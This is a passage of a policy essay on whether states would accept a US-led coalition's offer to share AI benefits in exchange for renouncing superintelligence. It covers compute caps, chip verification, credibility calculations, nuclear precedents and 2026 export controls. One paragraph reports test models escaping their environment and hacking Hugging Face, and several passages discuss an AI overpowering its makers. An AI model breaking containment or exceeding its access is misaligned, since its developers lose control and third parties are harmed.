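A fixed limit on training compute, the obvious thing to measure, would soon permit much more capable systems than its drafters intended. Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2 times) a year, or tenfold every two years. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, a figure that Belfield describes as a common threshold for extra scrutiny. After two years, a legal run could achieve what once took 10²⁷ operations, and after four years, what once took 10²⁸. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to cut the cap to 10²⁵ after two years and 10²⁴ after four, and persuade countries to give up runs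 that had been legal.

The problem would be far worse during the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner predicted. A decade of algorithmic progress in one year would make the same compute 100,000 times as effective. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes, so the IAEA can keep using its "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, warned that any such quantity for compute would keep changing.

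The calculation assumes that the capped country learns the better algorithms, which the coalition would try to keep secret. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because Soviet spies got through the security at Los Alamos. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded that key AI ideas would leak despite similar secrecy, leaving rivals close behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) includes his study among the 43 works it covers.

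Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives researchers concepts for describing strategic problems and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Researchers can also learn from finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. For example, the comparison with plutonium shows why a fixed compute cap would not work. Her sample probably makes the analogy look somewhat more useful than it is, because she selected works that explicitly draw on nuclear experience and make recommendations for AI. Writers who found nothing to learn from the analogy were less likely to be included.

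An alternative is to set limits on what a model can do. A Carnegie Endowment primer (2024) describes "if-then commitments," in which a developer agrees in advance to adopt specified protections if a model shows a specified dangerous capability. For example, if tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer might have to secure the model's weights against foreign spies before developing it further. This approach avoids the drifting compute cap and leaves countries free to build models without dangerous capabilities.

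Capability tests often come late, though. Belfield points out that developers may discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, which is why governments use compute as a rough warning sign. A large training run could trigger the tests, and their results could determine what happens next. Someone would have to keep lowering the compute threshold as algorithms improved, but a slightly outdated threshold for testing would do less harm than an outdated cap.

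If-then limits, which depend on what a model can do, would also change Aschenbrenner's bargain. They would naturally apply to the coalition's models as well, and he gave no sign of wanting that.

Horowitz and Kahn have a more basic objection to drawing a nuclear-style line between safe and dangerous AI. Even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, but AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance, as the value of engines and machine guns did. They concede that superintelligence might be different if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Aschenbrenner's offer is specifically about superintelligence, so this possible exception matters. If he is right about the advantage, there is a threshold worth guarding. But countries would approach it through a series of useful, legal models, and it may be hard to say which of them is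 the last safe one.

### Checking compliance

Belfield would begin with a registry that gave every advanced chip a unique ID, then track each chip from owner to owner and audit a random sample. Inspectors could later send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspector would learn nothing else about the work, which would help protect commercial secrets, but the method covers only chips that inspectors know about. A busy chip might also be doing something innocent, such as running a model for a hospital, so inspectors would need a way to tell the difference.

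O'Keefe acknowledged that nobody knew whether states could verify an agreement at an acceptable cost. Safeguards built into chips might help, but he could not say how well they would withstand a government determined to defeat them. He proposed combining international inspections with reviews by other members and ordinary intelligence work. He also noted that nuclear inspection methods took decades to develop.

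The United States still has trouble tracking where exported chips go. In 2024 the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into suspected diversion to China. In November 2026 lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled the diversion investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). If tracking one large customer's chips is this difficult, verifying a global agreement would require much better records.

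Even a perfect chip registry would not detect the theft of a model, because a thief can copy one without moving any hardware. Toner told Wiblin that the United States was not on track to prevent China from stealing its most advanced models. She thinks that trying to stop dangerous models from spreading is a losing battle, and that countries should use the time before a capability becomes widely available to build defenses against it. Aschenbrenner applies similar reasoning to open-weight models, which he would release only if defenses had kept up. This approach seems sensible for models that could help people make bioweapons, and vaccines and better disease surveillance would be good benefits to share. The approach offers much less protection against superintelligence if being first is as decisive as Aschenbrenner believed.

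## Would other states accept the offer and believe it?

If being first is that decisive, a country that agrees to stay out of the race gives up a chance at an enormous prize. Whether it should agree depends on a rough comparison. Let B be the value of the promised benefits and q the chance that the coalition delivers them. Let V be the value of building superintelligence first, p the country's chance of doing so, and C the cost of trying. The country should accept if

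*q × B > p × V − C*

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 100, V is 1,000 and C is 20. A country with a 5 percent chance of success can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from its own project, so it should accept if it thinks the promise is more than 30 percent likely to be kept. A country with a 20 percent chance can expect 200 − 20 = 180, which is more than the 100 the coalition is offering, so it should refuse even if it is sure the promise will be kept.

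With these numbers, the promised benefits change a country's decision only when p is between 2 and 12 percent. Below 2 percent, the project isn't worth its cost, and the country would drop it whatever it thought of the promise. Above 12 percent, no promise is good enough, so Aschenbrenner's plan requires a large lead before the offer is made to China.

The United Arab Emirates is probably near the bottom of that range or below it. China is probably above it, since its best models are only months behind. Anthropic argued in 2026 that a lead of 12 to 24 months was still possible if the US and its allies stopped chip smuggling and distillation, which implies that the US and its allies didn't yet have a lead that long.

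The formula also assigns a broken promise a value of zero, but the value could be negative, because the coalition might use its superintelligence against a country that had dismantled its own project. If betrayal were 200 worse than losing the race with a second-rate AI of its own, the country with a 5 percent chance would need to be about 77 percent sure that the coalition would keep its promise, up from 30 percent.

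### A promise from the winner

The coalition's lead makes China more willing to accept the offer, but it also makes the promise harder to believe. As the coalition pulls ahead, p falls, but so does the coalition's need to keep its word. This is a commitment problem, because the coalition will later have the power, and perhaps a reason, to break its promise.

When Patel raised this, Aschenbrenner answered that AIs would help with enforcement. Another part of the interview suggests how they might. Discussing checks on the American government, he proposed training AIs to follow the Constitution, much as generals must refuse unlawful orders. In principle, the United States could also train its AIs to follow a treaty and refuse to attack any country that had signed it. To rely on this, Chinese officials would need to know how the Americans had trained those systems and that nobody had retrained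 them since. A single inspection might establish how the systems had been trained, but confirming that they hadn't been retrained would require continuous access to highly secret computers, which the stronger party could end whenever it liked.

Aschenbrenner's own breakout argument is also a problem for his regime. He thinks agreements fail when a party can gain a great deal by cheating, and a China that secretly built superintelligence would no longer depend on the coalition. He answers that the coalition would be too far ahead for this to work, but that requires its lead to last as long as the treaty. If AI progress eventually slowed, even a modest allowance of compute might bring China close enough to make breakout tempting again. The coalition, meanwhile, could withdraw openly instead of cheating in secret.

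The best reason to trust the promise is that a coalition made vastly richer by superintelligence might be able to supply other countries with medicines and energy at little cost to itself. That makes the economic half of the offer fairly believable. The pledge not to use superintelligence against other states is harder to trust, because a future president might see an advantage in breaking it.

### What happened in 1946

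The United States made a comparable offer when it was the only country with the bomb. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

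The Soviet Union saw this as a way to make American dominance permanent. It would have to open its territory and stop its research, while the Americans would keep their weapons for the time being and would never lose their knowledge. Soviet diplomats proposed banning and destroying the weapons first. The talks stalled, and the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949.

Aschenbrenner could reply that Washington made its offer too early. Stalin had excellent spies and good reason to expect a bomb within a few years, so his p was high and no plausible benefits would have been enough. That is a fair reply, but a leading state can easily overrate its lead. Patel recalled in the interview that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had hoped to secure the world's uranium deposits for America, but the Soviet Union turned out to have large deposits of its own. Baruch's offer also included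 the eventual surrender of the leading state's own weapons, and Aschenbrenner's includes no equivalent.

By the time the NPT was signed in 1968, the United States had lost its nuclear lead, and each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. The two had submitted identical drafts of the treaty the year before. It let both keep their arsenals and was aimed mainly at other countries. This precedent suggests that the United States and China might jointly persuade the UAE to stay out of superintelligence, but it is much weaker evidence that the United States could persuade China.

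### Would a rival wait for the offer?

A country that is losing the race could also try to stop the leader, a third choice that the formula leaves out. Patel asked why China wouldn't invade Taiwan, where the chips come from, or blow up an American data center, if the alternative was certain defeat. Aschenbrenner admitted that it might, and that it could attack a data center without leaving proof that it was responsible. He compared the situation in Taiwan to a Cold War in which all the world's uranium had been in Berlin.

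In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this danger. They expect any bid for a monopoly on superintelligence to provoke sabotage, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A rival could begin by spying and quietly corrupting training runs, move on to cyberattacks on cooling and power, and finally fire missiles at the data centers. Building the data centers underground would take three to five times as long and still leave them open to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and his coauthors want governments to preserve this vulnerability, as the superpowers did in 1972 when they agreed to limit missile defenses.

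The coalition's promises would also be more believable if China could still wreck the coalition's data centers, because the coalition would then have a strong reason to keep its word. But Aschenbrenner wants to approach China as that threat is fading, when the promises are least believable. For the standoff to hold, however, China would have to recognize the decisive training run in time, and a mistaken attack on an ordinary data center could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

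Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Aschenbrenner's premises and argue that these premises are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let a state defeat a nuclear power, that state's rivals have reason to attack before it finishes building one. They see only three exceptions: the rivals might not understand what is at stake, the project might stay secret, or the race might be close enough for the rivals to think they could win. But Aschenbrenner expects China to understand the stakes, a project on the scale he describes would be hard to hide, and he wants to avoid a close race above all.

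They also expect the project to endanger the country that wins. A system that can overpower foreign militaries could overpower its makers if they lost control of it. Even under control, it would give a few officials unprecedented power at home. Countries that accepted the offer would therefore be relying on promises from a democracy that might not remain one.

Katzke and Futerman think the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. Suppose, for illustration, that a government scores 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. It should hold back if it is more than 50 percent sure that the other will, and inspections could provide that confidence. But if racing alone scored 5, the government would do better to race whatever the other did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and inspections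 alone would not change the government's choice.

Much of the disagreement is about how much a country would gain by winning the race alone. Aschenbrenner thinks winning is attractive because a country with a comfortable lead can probably keep superintelligence under control. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark thinks it almost certainly can't. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he calls the contest a "suicide race," in which both sides lose if either finishes. He wants each country to build AI tools it can control and adopt safety standards that keep AGI off the market until someone can show that it is safe. He expects governments to do this out of self-interest, as they do with drugs and aircraft. That seems optimistic, because their militaries also want the technology.

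An incident in July 2026 gives Tegmark's worry some support. Models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount in *Access is Not Safety* (2026). The episode shows that a leading developer can fail at containment well before superintelligence. It doesn't prove that control is impossible, because OpenAI had turned safeguards down for the test.

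Aschenbrenner replies to all these critics that a close race would be worse. If only three months separated the two sides, he argues, both would cut corners on safety, and new weapons would upset the military balance every few weeks. This is a persuasive argument against a close race, but the critics are mostly comparing his plan with mutual restraint.

Whether states can choose restraint depends on verification, and Katzke and Futerman are probably too hopeful about verification. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but the leading companies develop their most capable systems and their commercial products together.

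### Amodei's version

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a similar proposal with a different condition. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain military superiority through AI and share the benefits with a growing group of countries in exchange for their support for the coalition's "strategy to promote democracy." Like Aschenbrenner, he compared this to Atoms for Peace. The coalition would isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off taking the same bargain.

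Aschenbrenner promises China that the coalition will stay out of its affairs. But Amodei hoped that AI would help dissidents undermine repressive governments with tools that dictators could not block. The Chinese Communist Party might see benefits on Amodei's terms as having a negative value. B would then be negative in the formula, and the offer would become less attractive as the promise became more reliable.

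In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei moved partway toward Aschenbrenner's position. Members of his proposed coalition would keep full authority over their own affairs, and countries that were not natural allies could join if they met its standards. But those standards include rejecting AI-powered repression, so Beijing would still have to change how it governs. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. An analysis from Fudan University said Anthropic's policy work builds a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. Chinese officials who share that suspicion would trust the offer even less.

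### What the Mythos order taught other countries

For countries outside the race, the best recent evidence about American reliability comes from June 2026. On June 2 Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, NATO and other organizations access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find and exploit flaws in critical software. Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and a second model, Fable 5. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models off for everyone.

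The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Washington had broken no treaty, and the interruption lasted less than three weeks, but a hospital or power company that depended on the models would have had no warning and no appeal. The order also stretched laws on transferring sensitive technology to cover merely using a model, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Hosted access is the safest way to share a powerful model, but Washington could end it quickly, as the order showed.

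Nuclear customers had similar doubts in the 1970s. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission ran short of enrichment capacity and stopped taking new orders for reactor fuel. Brazil, which was building an American reactor, turned to West Germany the next year for a deal that included enrichment and reprocessing technology. A 1978 law then required the US government to seek stricter terms from existing customers. The US government's power to cut off fuel had helped restrain Taiwan, but Brazil's fear of being cut off gave it a reason to want its own supply.

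Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey draw a comparable lesson from the Mythos order. They argue that countries such as Sweden now have to choose between depending on foreign AI and falling behind without it. They propose that middle-sized economies pool their chips, energy and researchers to build frontier models together. Members would have guaranteed access and a say in how the models were trained. New techniques for spreading one training run across several countries make this more practical, though nobody has demonstrated the most attractive ones at the largest scale. Europe also has only about a tenth of the United States' computing power for AI.

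Such a partnership might never get close to superintelligence, but it would be hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's offer, under which most countries would give up this kind of project. His proposal could instead admit the partnership's members to the inner coalition, where they would share control as well as benefits. That would probably persuade Sweden more easily than a promise of access, but the coalition would be larger and have more secrets to protect.

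Chinese open-weight models from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek give these countries another option. The models are cheap, and neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a downloaded copy. A country can use them without giving up its own project, so the coalition's offer is worth only what it adds to what these models already provide. If free models already provided 60 of the 100 units of benefit in the earlier example, B would fall to 40. To accept, the country with a 5 percent chance of success would then have to be more than 75 percent sure that the coalition would keep its promise.

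The Chinese models trail the best American systems, and their developers could stop publishing new ones. Running them for a whole country also takes a lot of chips, so American export policy still affects countries that choose Chinese software.

### Where policy stands

Neither of Washington's main approaches to AI exports includes the exchange Aschenbrenner proposed. A July 2025 executive order promotes sales of packages of American chips, models and applications abroad, but buyers don't have to renounce superintelligence. The Commerce Department's rule of November 16, 2026, restricts chip sales to data centers abroad without offering benefits to countries that renounce superintelligence.

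The US–China talks in Chengdu in July did not produce such a bargain either, according to Reuters. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (August 2026) described the two countries as moving further apart. China can already see the United States withholding chips to protect its lead, but the United States has not yet publicly offered China anything in return for accepting that lead.
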